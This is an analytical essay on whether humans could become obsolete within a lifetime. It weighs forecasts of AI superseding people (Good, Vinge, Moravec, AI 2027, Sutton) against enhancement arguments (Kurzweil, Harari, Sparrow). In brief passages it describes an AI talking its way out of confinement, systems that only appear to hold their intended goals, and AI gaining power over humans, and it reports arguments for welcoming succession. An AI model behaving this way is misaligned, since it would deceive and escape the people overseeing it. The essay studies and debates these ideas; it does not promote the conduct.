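# Could Homo sapiens become obsolete within a human lifetime?

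## What it would mean for a species to become obsolete

Human obsolescence is the idea that the economy, government and science could stop depending on biological humans (*Homo sapiens*). At present people hold public office, own companies, and do or direct most of the work and research. Since at least the 1990s some technologists and philosophers have predicted that this will end within a generation or a lifetime, because artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology or nanotechnology will produce something that does these jobs better. Others think the prediction is wrong, and a few think it is confused.

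"A lifetime" here means about 80 years from 2026, or until about 2106. "A generation" ends in the mid-2050s. The dates matter because much of the disagreement is about timing. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture has no date, so one can accept it and still reject a forecast for 2106. Bostrom also asked sceptics whether they doubt that a given technology will ever work or only that it will work in the next 50 or 200 years, and the second doubt is enough to reject the claim examined here.

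### Obsolete for what, and compared with what

John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, gives the fullest definition in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* (2022), where obsolescence is the state of no longer being useful or used. Usefulness has to be measured against a goal or standard, so a thing can only be obsolete for some purpose. Obsolescence is also comparative. Danaher's example is a thirty-year-old computer whose word processor and calculator still run, but which cannot take current software, is open to viruses, and may not connect to the internet. Although the computer itself has not changed, it is obsolete because newer machines serve its owner's goals better.

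Danaher uses the word neutrally. His examples include old age and disability, and he rejects the idea that usefulness measures the worth of a life.

In people, obsolescence is a mismatch between what they can do and what the society around them wants done. Danaher lists three ways in which the mismatch can arise:

- A person's capacities decline, through accident, illness or age.
- The standards change while the capacities stay the same. The move from farming to industry after the 1750s did this to many workers. It can also happen without any new technology, as when a Catholic priest loses social usefulness because the Church has lost influence.
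- Rivals improve, so that a performance as good as ever is now comparatively poor.

His main example of improving rivals is the human computers, people who were very good at arithmetic, in their heads or on paper, and were once in great demand for scientific and military research. Digital computers then raised the expected performance to a level that no person could match. The human computers were as able as before, but employers stopped wanting their skill, and nobody had a reason to train the next generation in it. This matters for a whole species because a skill that nobody teaches dies out with the people who have it. Improving rivals can therefore cause a real decline in capacities some decades later.

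Of the three mechanisms, predictions about the species rely mostly on improving rivals. Human biology has changed very little in the past 40,000 years, as Danaher notes, and few forecasters expect people to get worse at things. Standards tend to change after the rivals improve. If self-driving vehicles prove safer and cheaper than human drivers, for example, employers would have reason to replace their drivers. In Danaher's more extreme version, law and custom come to treat driving by hand much as they now treat drink-driving, even if people still drive as well as they do now.

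According to Danaher, the impact of obsolescence depends partly on the pace of change, people's ability to retrain, and society's ability to find other outlets for them. For example, a displaced worker with three years to adjust would probably fare worse than one with thirty.

The human computers lost one trade, which Danaher calls narrow obsolescence. General obsolescence covers a broad range of activities, conceivably all of them, and the line between the two is blurred. The prediction about *Homo sapiens* lies well towards the general end, but it does not have to include every activity. People could lose their place in domains as large as the economy, government and science and still matter to one another as friends, parents or opponents at cards. Danaher doubts that complete general obsolescence is a coherent idea. He also distinguishes actual from perceived obsolescence, since employers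 sometimes write off elderly workers who can still do the job. Institutions could make the same mistake on a larger scale, so evidence that they had stopped relying on people would not by itself prove that people had become less capable than the alternatives.

### The possible rivals

The rivals in these predictions are either machines or technologically altered descendants of today's humans. Supersession occurs when either replaces humans in their leading role, whether or not ordinary humans survive.

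For machines, the usual benchmark is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it more precisely as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the capacity to store new memories, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises for excluding physical tasks such as locomotion. An AI could therefore meet either definition even if no machine could yet rewire a house.

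A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) describes two kinds. A weak superintelligence is a human-level mind running very fast, perhaps a thousand times faster than a brain. A strong superintelligence is qualitatively better than a human mind, which speed alone would not achieve, just as speeding up a dog's brain would not produce a human intellect.

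In the same work, a posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that it is no longer clearly human by current standards. Bostrom allows several origins for such a being, including a wholly artificial one. The routes that begin with a human distinguish posthumans from AI in general, and two of them recur in the debate.

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so the person who develops from them can pass the change to their children. It cannot help anyone already born. Somatic gene therapy alters cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the changes.

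The other is brain emulation, or uploading, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as the original would. Bostrom describes three steps. Microscopes scan preserved brain tissue slice by slice. Software reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer then runs the combined model. An emulation must reproduce the internal causes of a person's behaviour, at some chosen level of biological detail, as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation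 would find the memory or report that there was none. An emulation would run on a machine but have a mind descended from a human's, so it does not fit neatly into either kind of rival. Because it would be software, copying a skilled worker might take minutes or hours.

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology that could serve either kind of rival. Nanoscale machines would build objects by positioning atoms or molecules individually. The central device is the assembler, a computer-controlled molecular construction machine. Bostrom compares it to the ribosome, the structure in living cells that links amino acids into proteins in an order set by genetic instructions. An assembler would build almost any chemically stable structure, including another assembler, so assemblers could become plentiful and cheap. In these predictions, molecular manufacturing matters mainly as a way to build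 very powerful computers, repair cells, or scan a brain finely enough to emulate it.

### Four readings of the claim

"Humans will be obsolete by 2106" can mean at least four things:

- Economic: human work is not needed.
- Political: human decisions do not count.
- Biological: altered descendants outclass ordinary humans.
- Demographic: there are fewer humans.

For the economic reading, Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" to mean AI that performs almost all tasks more effectively and more cheaply than people, and so makes human labour economically obsolete. Unlike their AGI, it covers physical tasks. Obsolescence in this sense can be partial. In the FUTURES Podcast interview *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher said that between 60 and 70 per cent of working-age adults in most Western European countries take part in the labour force, so 30 to 40 per cent already do not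 work for a living. He would call the world radically changed once the share not working passed half. However, that share doesn't show whether anyone still needs human work, which is what matters for the economic reading, because a rich society might choose leisure while its members' work was still well worth paying for.

On the political reading, obsolescence means losing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Their votes, strikes and purchases would no longer change what happens. In what the paper terms relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, so living standards would be a poor guide to whether it was happening.

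On the biological reading, the rivals are posthumans descended from humans. In *What Comes After Homo Sapiens?*, the physician Don Simborg imagines a successor species, *Homo nouveau*, but admits that the line between one species and the next is unclear. The biological reading requires a large gap in capacities between altered and unaltered people, whether or not taxonomists would class them as separate species.

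The demographic reading fits Danaher's definition poorly, because population size doesn't measure how useful people are. It still belongs here because a smaller population could do less of the world's work and governing, however capable each person was.

Any one of the four readings could come true with the other three false. If only the economic reading came true, machines would do nearly all the work, while people lived on shares in the firms that own the machines, or on payments from the state, and elected governments whose decisions took effect. Their bodies would be unaltered and their numbers steady. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this arrangement to decay, because a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. But that is a prediction about what the loss of work would cause, and someone who disputes it can accept the economic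 reading and reject the political one without contradiction.

People could also become obsolete only in the political sense. AI systems might decide investment, hiring and legislation while people went on laying bricks and nursing patients because robots for those jobs were too expensive. People's labour would still be in demand, but they would have no influence over those decisions. Enslaved people have often been in roughly that position, though under human masters.

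On the biological reading, a hundred thousand adults with edited genomes would not make Homo sapiens obsolete, even if they outdid everyone else at whatever they attempted. They would be far too few to run a world of billions. Employers would still need the unaltered majority, who would still have nearly all the votes.

Population decline alone need not make humans obsolete. Bostrom estimates that about 5 million people were alive 10,000 years ago, fewer than now live in many cities. They had no rivals at anything we would call work, government or knowledge. A future population of one or two billion could run its own affairs just as completely.

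None of the four entails extinction. Danaher points out that something must still exist to be obsolescent, and in the FUTURES Podcast interview he said he expected human activities to become less significant, not humans to die out. Kulveit and colleagues think that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction if people lost the resources they need to live, but that further causal step needs its own defence. Extinction doesn't entail obsolescence either. A pandemic that killed everyone in 2040 might well do so while everything people had built still depended on them.

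The biological reading comes closest to an exception. Bostrom distinguishes two ways for the species to end: it could die out and leave nothing behind, or it could change into one or more forms of life too different to count as *Homo sapiens*. In the second case, the species could end without anyone dying early. But Bostrom warns that the word "posthuman" does not imply that no humans are left. The time limit makes complete replacement harder still. Some of the unaltered children born in 2026 will live past 80, so a complete change by 2106 would have to reach people already alive, which germline editing cannot do.

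## The view that machines will supersede humans within decades

The oldest form of the prediction concerns machines. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. The case has gained detail since then, but its outline has hardly changed:

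1. Minds are physical processes.
2. Engineers can therefore build machines that match human minds.
3. People can copy, speed up and enlarge a machine, which they cannot do with a brain.
4. Machines as good as human researchers can do AI research, and so improve their own successors.
5. Competition makes firms and governments use the machines.
6. Humans fall behind on everything that anyone can measure.

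Some of these claims are arguments that a reader can test by reasoning, while others are empirical predictions that could prove wrong even if all the reasoning around them is sound.

### Matching the brain

The claim that minds are physical is philosophical, and the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose have both argued that a computer could not have a mind even if the claim is true. But the prediction doesn't require machines to have minds, only to perform well enough. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) started from Turing's practical definition, on which a machine thinks if it can answer questions over a teleprinter much as a person would. He answered the objection that machines have no motives because they feel no pleasure or pain by pointing out that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives. Obsolescence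 depends on what a rival can do, so a machine that was better than humans at engineering, for example, could supersede them in that work even if it had no inner life.

It is uncertain whether engineers can get that performance out of a machine, and for decades those who expected it based their forecasts on computer hardware. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) began with the retina, the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system. He compared its detection of edges and motion with equivalent computer-vision programs and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match it. Scaled up to the whole brain, the estimate was ten trillion per second, equal to ten thousand average supercomputers of the time. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a ten-thousandfold gain takes about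 27 years. Moravec allowed just under fifty years for hardware to match even the best-developed human abilities.

The estimate depends heavily on how much computing a single neuron does. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop where experts disagreed about this. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. Others suspected that neurons were far more capable than people thought, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge conceded, superhuman machines might never arrive, and hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design of more complex chips.

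Human-level machines need suitable software as well as fast hardware. Moravec noted that in the early 1970s programs could reason about as well as college freshmen, while a robot arm with a camera could need hours to locate and lift a handful of toy blocks. He argued that animals' sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it and machines can match them sooner. He expected robots to retrace animal evolution, from reptile-like machines in the 2000s to human-level reasoning in the 2030s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from similar trends and has long given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, but he expects people to merge with the machines.

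### Machines that design better machines

If the bet succeeds, the machine will have some advantages over humans just by being a machine. I. J. Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. He also thought machines could be linked closely enough to act as one, whereas people working together have to talk. Neurons, he suggested, may already be as small as they can usefully be, and the head about as large as the body can carry. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, add that much of what a person knows is lost at death, whereas an AI system can pass what it has learned to others at once.

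This part of the case rests mostly on argument, since copying software is routine. The size of the speed advantage is more speculative, because fast components do not guarantee fast thought. If a machine thought a million times faster than its owners, it would have about 2,700 years of thinking time for each of their days. Vinge used that ratio to argue that nobody could keep such a machine confined for long, because it would eventually think of helpful advice that would incidentally set it free.

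Good is best known for claiming that machines could do AI research themselves. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, after which people would hand over all the problems of science and no longer need to work. In the 1962 paper, engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a human baby, and slightly more again to reach that of the baby Newton. They educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. In 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence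 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The step from the definition to a better machine is valid, but an explosion also requires a high enough rate of return. Suppose each gain in ability leads to a further gain *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to twice the first one (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). If *r* is 0.9, they add up to ten times the first. The gains continue until they meet some physical limit only if *r* stays at 1 or above. The value of *r* is an empirical question, and it may fall as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines superb at retrieving information but mostly uninspired at music and poetry, though he thought the odds were against it. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe the explosion as theoretical and not yet empirically validated.

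Machines could supersede humans without an intelligence explosion, however. In Moravec's forecast, robots catch up with people through ordinary growth in computing power and only then start to design their successors. A limit on machine intelligence would prevent this only if it lay at or below the human level. An explosion matters more for the timing, since it could reduce decades of further progress to months.

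### Why people would use them

Vinge argued that competition would leave people little choice about putting such machines in charge. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which bans it ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would favour the more dangerous model. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought the human era would end shortly after it arrived. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

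Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, took these forecasts seriously. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) extended the warning from robotics to genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because the products of all three could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single self-replicating robot, microbe or nanomachine can become many. Small groups might build them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require.

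Much of what Joy feared was destruction, such as an engineered plague or runaway nanomachines that consume the biosphere, which would kill people without making them obsolete. But his worry about robotics was about obsolescence. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and thought it would then be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

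Joy illustrated what might follow by quoting Moravec's comparison with the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which disappeared within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in placental mammals from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive up prices until humans could not afford to live. He added that governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

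Joy also disagreed with Vinge about whether people could stop. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that societies would give up the most dangerous lines of research, and cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The precedent is an awkward fit, as Joy partly recognised, because companies develop the newer technologies for profit, and their commercial and military uses are hard to separate. Vinge gives an argument about incentives, but the claim that no treaty will ever outweigh them is a guess about politics.

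### *AI 2027* and later forecasts

The best-known recent version of the case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its systems above all to speed up AI research. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he expected AI to automate programming first, then the rest of AI research. The resulting superintelligence would work out how to automate everything else, including plumbing. He thought it might take a year or less to get from systems not very different from those of 2025 to superintelligence.

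*AI 2027* quantifies Good's general claim about explosions with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress a company makes in one week with AI's help. The multiplier takes into account the time that experiments take. In the scenario, it is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. It covers only improved algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, while the other half comes from more computing power.

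The scenario also includes a calculation of diminishing returns. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have reached the limits of the method after five to ten years, AI systems reach them in 18 to 37 days, with costs between 32 and about 1,000 times lower. A higher multiplier means the limits are reached sooner but does not raise them, so the forecast also depends on the limits being well beyond human ability.

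*AI 2027* describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows. During 2027, the AI in the scenario goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at all tasks, though the authors think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. According to a note from November 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true as written, but it also gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

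Ross Douthat, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times*, disputed the timing. He argued that even if a superintelligence had designed a robot plumber, manufacturing it would still require land, factories and supply chains, and he guessed that mass production would take another five to ten years. Kokotajlo expected it to go substantially faster, because a president who feared China would remove the regulations. The forecast for physical work therefore depends on the claim about competition as well as on the machines' abilities.

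The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, now publishes regular forecasts for what it calls the Automated Coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast had by then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly again and that they were somewhat more confident in their model. These forecasts cover only software engineering, so concluding that humans will become obsolete in general also requires accepting the claims about AI research, physical work and competition.

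### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that there is no single scale of intelligence, though talk of machines matching and then surpassing people seems to assume one. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Human intelligence is one specialised set of abilities among many possible ones. Engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will be worse at each task than a specialist. Kelly expected hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, many better than people in several respects but none better in all.

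Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponentially growing effort adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion.

The point about scales is right, but it doesn't refute the prediction. Good's definition refers to intellectual activities, and one can compare a machine with a person at chess, drug design and contract law separately. If the machine wins each comparison, nobody needs a common measure. Different machines could also win different comparisons. Kelly observed that no single machine beats an average person at everything physical, although machines as a class do. Cranes, diggers and looms have still taken over a great deal of physical work, and a collection of specialised artificial minds could do the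 same with mental work. The definition of the Automated Coder also avoids the problem, because it depends on a company's choice and doesn't mention intelligence.

Kelly's essay is a stronger objection to the idea that machines will overtake people in every ability at about the same time. Even in *AI 2027*, the leading system of early 2026 knows more facts than any human but is bad at simple tasks that take a long time. People stay useful for tasks that machines do badly, and some of those weaknesses could last.

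Kelly also attacked what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that greater intelligence would not make cells metabolise faster, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The progress multiplier already accounts for the time experiments take in AI research, where most of them run on computers. In medicine and robotics the delays could be much longer. Such delays are a serious difficulty for a scenario set in 2027, but a forecast for 2106 has room for several decades of slow experiments. Kelly called a superhuman AI highly unlikely, though not impossible, but still expected AI to remake everything in people's lives by the end of the century.

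### Predicting succession and welcoming it

Someone can believe that machines will supersede humans and dread it. Vinge thought the time after the human era could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction as one possibility. Kokotajlo told Douthat that *AI 2027* was a forecast, not a recommendation, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating AI in the United States. Good's attitude is less clear. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his statement that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but he also thought people would benefit only if the machine were docile enough to tell them how to control it.

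Hans Moravec was in favour of machines superseding humans. organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec* has extracts from *Mind Children* (1988), in which he foresaw a "genetic takeover", where human culture can continue without human biology once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. His 1993 essay describes a long, comfortable retirement for humanity, in which people keep the vote, deny it to robots, and live on taxes from robot companies built to obey the law. In *Robot* (1999), he called intelligent machines "children of our minds" and thought that people should want them to do better than their parents.

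The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a machine through rewards), holds a similar view. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for succession by machines instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: humanity has no unified government that could decide otherwise, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. The first three are predictions about people, and the last is a broad generalisation about intelligence and power. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton said that people can choose to see the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or see them as alien and be horrified.

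Moravec's comparison of the machines to children also includes the factual claim that they will share human goals and values. Kokotajlo thinks nobody can currently check this, because training may produce a system that only appears to pursue the intended goals, and developers cannot easily tell it from one that does. Joy thought a robotic existence would be so unlike a human one that the robots would in no sense be our children, even if they had begun as copies of human minds.

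## The view that humans will supersede themselves by enhancement

Moravec called intelligent machines the children of our minds. Other writers expect humanity's successors to be altered humans, in which case *Homo sapiens* would end by changing into something else.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017), in *Homo Deus*, thought it very likely that *Homo sapiens* would disappear "within a century or two". People would upgrade themselves, or at least some people, into beings that differ from us more than we differ from Neanderthals. His forecast allows for a disappearance as late as 2217, more than a hundred years after 2106.

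Elise Bohan, a historian of transhumanism (the movement to push past human biological limits with technology), wrote in *On becoming posthuman* (2019) that people had never before faced the possibility of transcending human nature "in the span of a single lifetime". She is firmer, but gives no date, in expecting that people will eventually become superhuman or develop more advanced beings that supersede them, barring major setbacks.

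Harari describes three paths. Biological engineers would rewrite genes, hormones and brain circuits. Cyborg engineers would join the body to devices, so that a surgeon in Stockholm could operate in Tokyo through bionic hands. The boldest path uses no organic parts at all. It would produce the kind of machines discussed in the previous section, unless the software started as an emulation of someone's brain. In support of the biological path, Harari argues that fairly small changes turned *Homo erectus*, who made flint knives, into a species that makes spaceships. The comparison suggests that small changes can have large effects, but engineers would still have to work out which changes to make, and evolution took more than a million years to find them.

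Harari also calls it a waste of time to predict the world of 2100 or 2200. Once people can re-engineer minds, they can change what those minds want, and people today can't foresee the result. If so, nobody can say now whether the successors would have any use for unaltered humans.

### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil gives the most definite timetable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would keep up with machines by linking their neurons to computers through microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels, and that the non-biological part of human thought would eventually far exceed the biological part. He expected this combined intelligence to drive a period of extremely rapid change, the "Singularity", which he dated to 2045. Kurzweil does not regard this as the end of humanity, because he thinks going beyond current limits is characteristic of humans.

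The date depends on technology continuing to improve exponentially. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, doubts that it will. He imagines philosophers in Ming China, during nearly 300 years of peace, predicting a future without war. Computer hardware did improve exponentially for decades, but he notes that cancer survival and antibiotic discovery did not.

Bohan raised a different doubt in FUTURES Podcast's *Future Superhuman w/ Elise Bohan* (2022), where she said that nobody could add orders of magnitude more intelligence to their mind and "still be you". If she is right, merging would not save anyone from being superseded, and the result would be hard to tell apart from replacement by machines. But she also said that her five-year-old self no longer exists in any full sense, which may support Kurzweil's view. Few people think of growing up as being replaced,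 and they might not think of a merger that way either if it took decades and each step felt like learning something.

### Why some think enhancement is necessary

Bohan thinks humanity needs greater intelligence to survive. Human brains evolved when people lived much as their grandparents had, and she says this "ape brain" is almost a category of risk in itself. Nuclear weapons have led to many near misses in about 70 years, even though only states have built them. Like Joy, she fears weapons that small groups could make. She imagines an engineered pathogen as contagious as measles (each case infecting perhaps 16 others) and as deadly as Ebola. She doubts that people with present-day minds could live with such technologies for hundreds of years, so she calls this a "make-or-break century", give or take a century or two.

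The urgency depends on the yearly risk of catastrophe, which she does not estimate. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 45 per cent over 80 years and 5 per cent over 300. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chances are about 92 and 74 per cent. The lower risk would give people much more time to find another remedy, such as better treaties or tighter control of laboratories.

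Even if humanity needs cleverer minds, they need not be human, and Bohan herself looks mainly to AI. Cleverer people could also design more destructive weapons. Bohan blames many present failures on short-term thinking and perverse incentives, which intelligence alone might not cure. When her interviewer, Luke Robert Mason, objected that the same flawed brains would build the new ones, she agreed that they might fail. She says "the only way out is through", but is uncomfortable saying it.

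People might also enhance themselves to stay competitive with machines. Bohan rejects this motive because many people developing AI favour a universal basic income and don't want anyone's identity to depend on a job. In *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, Danaher thinks enhancement is unlikely to work as a defence against automation because enhancement technologies are still basic and not improving quickly.

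### Yesterday's child

Suppose that enhancement does work, and keeps getting better. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, argues that it would then make the enhanced obsolete too:

1. Genetic enhancement is well beyond present abilities, so anyone who treats it as a near prospect must assume rapid progress.
2. With rapid progress, embryos edited in one year receive better enhancements than those edited the year before.
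3. Major genetic enhancements have to be made in the embryo, so nobody can update theirs later.
4. Each year's enhanced children will therefore fall behind the children of later years.

Sparrow is sceptical of the rapid progress himself. He grants it to the advocates of enhancement in order to show them what would follow.

The argument does not apply to cures, because the health a treatment gives a patient does not go out of date when a better treatment appears, whereas an enhancement can always be improved on. It also applies less to enhancements that people can replace. Someone with a powered exoskeleton could buy a newer one, and Kurzweil's merged humans might update their software. Sparrow warns that brain implants could be harder to replace, because the brain may have to learn to use them in early childhood, as deaf children's brains do with cochlear implants.

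He uses children conceived in 2030, 2035 and 2040 as his example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that editing adds 10 points to a score employers care about for children conceived in 2030, 20 for those conceived in 2035 and 30 for those conceived in 2040. In 2050 the eldest are about 20 and are the most able adults looking for work. Five years later they compete with 20-year-olds who score 10 points more. By 2060, aged 30, they are 20 points behind the newest applicants. If the trend continues until they are 65, the gap is 90 points. They still have their full original advantage over an unedited person, but in Danaher's terms their rivals, who are younger people, have improved.

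Sparrow (2015) assumes that enhancements will improve at roughly the pace of consumer electronics, where a product looks clunky after five years and embarrassing after ten. At that pace, he estimates, the 20 or 30 years that people now spend at their peak relative to others would shrink to two or three, in their early twenties. If improvements took decades, people's relative decline would be much like ordinary ageing. Schaefer (2019), in *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, thinks slow progress is far more realistic.

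Parents would have trouble choosing when to conceive, since waiting would always get their child better genes. Whenever they chose, their child would be inferior, by their own standards, to those born later. Employers would prefer people with newer enhancements, and the date of a person's enhancement would become a new basis for social rank. Governments could not solve this by giving everyone the same enhancement, because it would go out of date as well.

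Sparrow's deepest worry is that people would come to see themselves as products. He builds on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that genetic enhancement blurs the line between what is born and what is made. *Yesterday's child* adds that progress has to be towards something. To say that the 2040 children are better than the 2035 children, people need a common scale, and Sparrow expects them to settle on a few measures and eventually on one. Designers would also plan for each child's obsolescence, as manufacturers do with their goods. Enhanced people would still choose their own aims, but they would be the kind of thing that later versions supersede.

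This argument need not assume that genes determine character. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* quotes Habermas as saying that knowing about the intervention could change how a person relates to themselves, regardless of how much effect the genes had: "The change would take place in the mind."

### Whether outdated genes make an outdated person

Sparrow wrote that "it is people who will be made obsolete". The philosopher Julian Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, replies that this reduces people to their genes. He quotes Riddle and Butler, who accept that some aspect of a person can be obsolete for a given purpose but deny that the person can be, because people do not exist to serve purposes that others set. Klincewicz and Frank (2019), in *Genomic Obsolescence*, argue that if moral status rests on capacities such as reason, improving someone's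 reason does not lower anyone's status, just as a more powerful engine does not change which cars are subject to the speed limit. For the alternative view, that moral status rests on how people treat each other, they cite assisted reproduction, which looks technological but has not led society to treat the resulting children as products. That precedent is weaker than it seems, because children conceived this way have not been visibly better than those conceived a few years earlier.

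These replies are convincing about people's worth but much weaker against the claim that people would stop being useful, since someone with full moral status can still be turned down for a job. How much outdated genes would reduce a person's usefulness depends on the work. A 40-year-old surgeon from the 2030 cohort might have ten years more practice than a more gifted 30-year-old, and hospitals might prefer the experience. Sparrow's argument depends on the genetic gap outweighing that advantage, which is an empirical assumption about the size of the enhancements and the value of experience.

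Savulescu also objects that Sparrow gives comparisons too much weight. He imagines that editing doubles his lifespan from 80 years to 160, and that embryos edited a decade later will live to 320. If the state banned the first enhancement to spare him the comparison, he would be furious at losing 80 good years. Life expectancy was about 50 a century ago, and nobody thinks doctors should have left it there. The reply is strong for goods like health and long life, which are worth having even if others have more. It is weaker for abilities that people want in order to win a job or a university place, because the benefit of those abilities depends on rank.

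To address parents' regret, Savulescu proposes a ban on freezing embryos for long periods. Parents who waited ten years would then use a different egg and sperm and have a different child. A child born earlier could not complain that his parents should have waited, because if they had, he would never have existed, but he would still have to compete with younger people.

Danaher agrees that advocates of enhancement should address the problem of rapid obsolescence. But because he does not measure the worth of a life by its usefulness, he also sees obsolescence as a chance to let play, relationships and personal fulfilment matter more than productivity. Enhancement could serve those ends too, for example by making people more playful or more mindful. He also thinks AI is a far more immediate source of obsolescence than gene editing. If he is right, machines may have taken much of the work before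 the 2030 and 2035 cohorts could compete for it, and it would matter less which cohort employers preferred.

### People who decline to change

According to Sparrow, refusing enhancement would not protect anyone from comparison with the enhanced, because the genomes of the unenhanced become obsolete once even a small number of people pursue it. In the numerical example, an unedited child conceived in 2030 starts 10 points behind and is never ahead.

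This is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's own definition, which counts genes as obsolete only if someone once selected them as the best available. Nobody selected an unedited genome, and Sparrow says that obsolescence is the wrong way to understand natural genetic differences. He could answer that the unedited genome has become the version that parents no longer choose. Either way, having an outdated genome is a much weaker form of obsolescence than no longer being needed.

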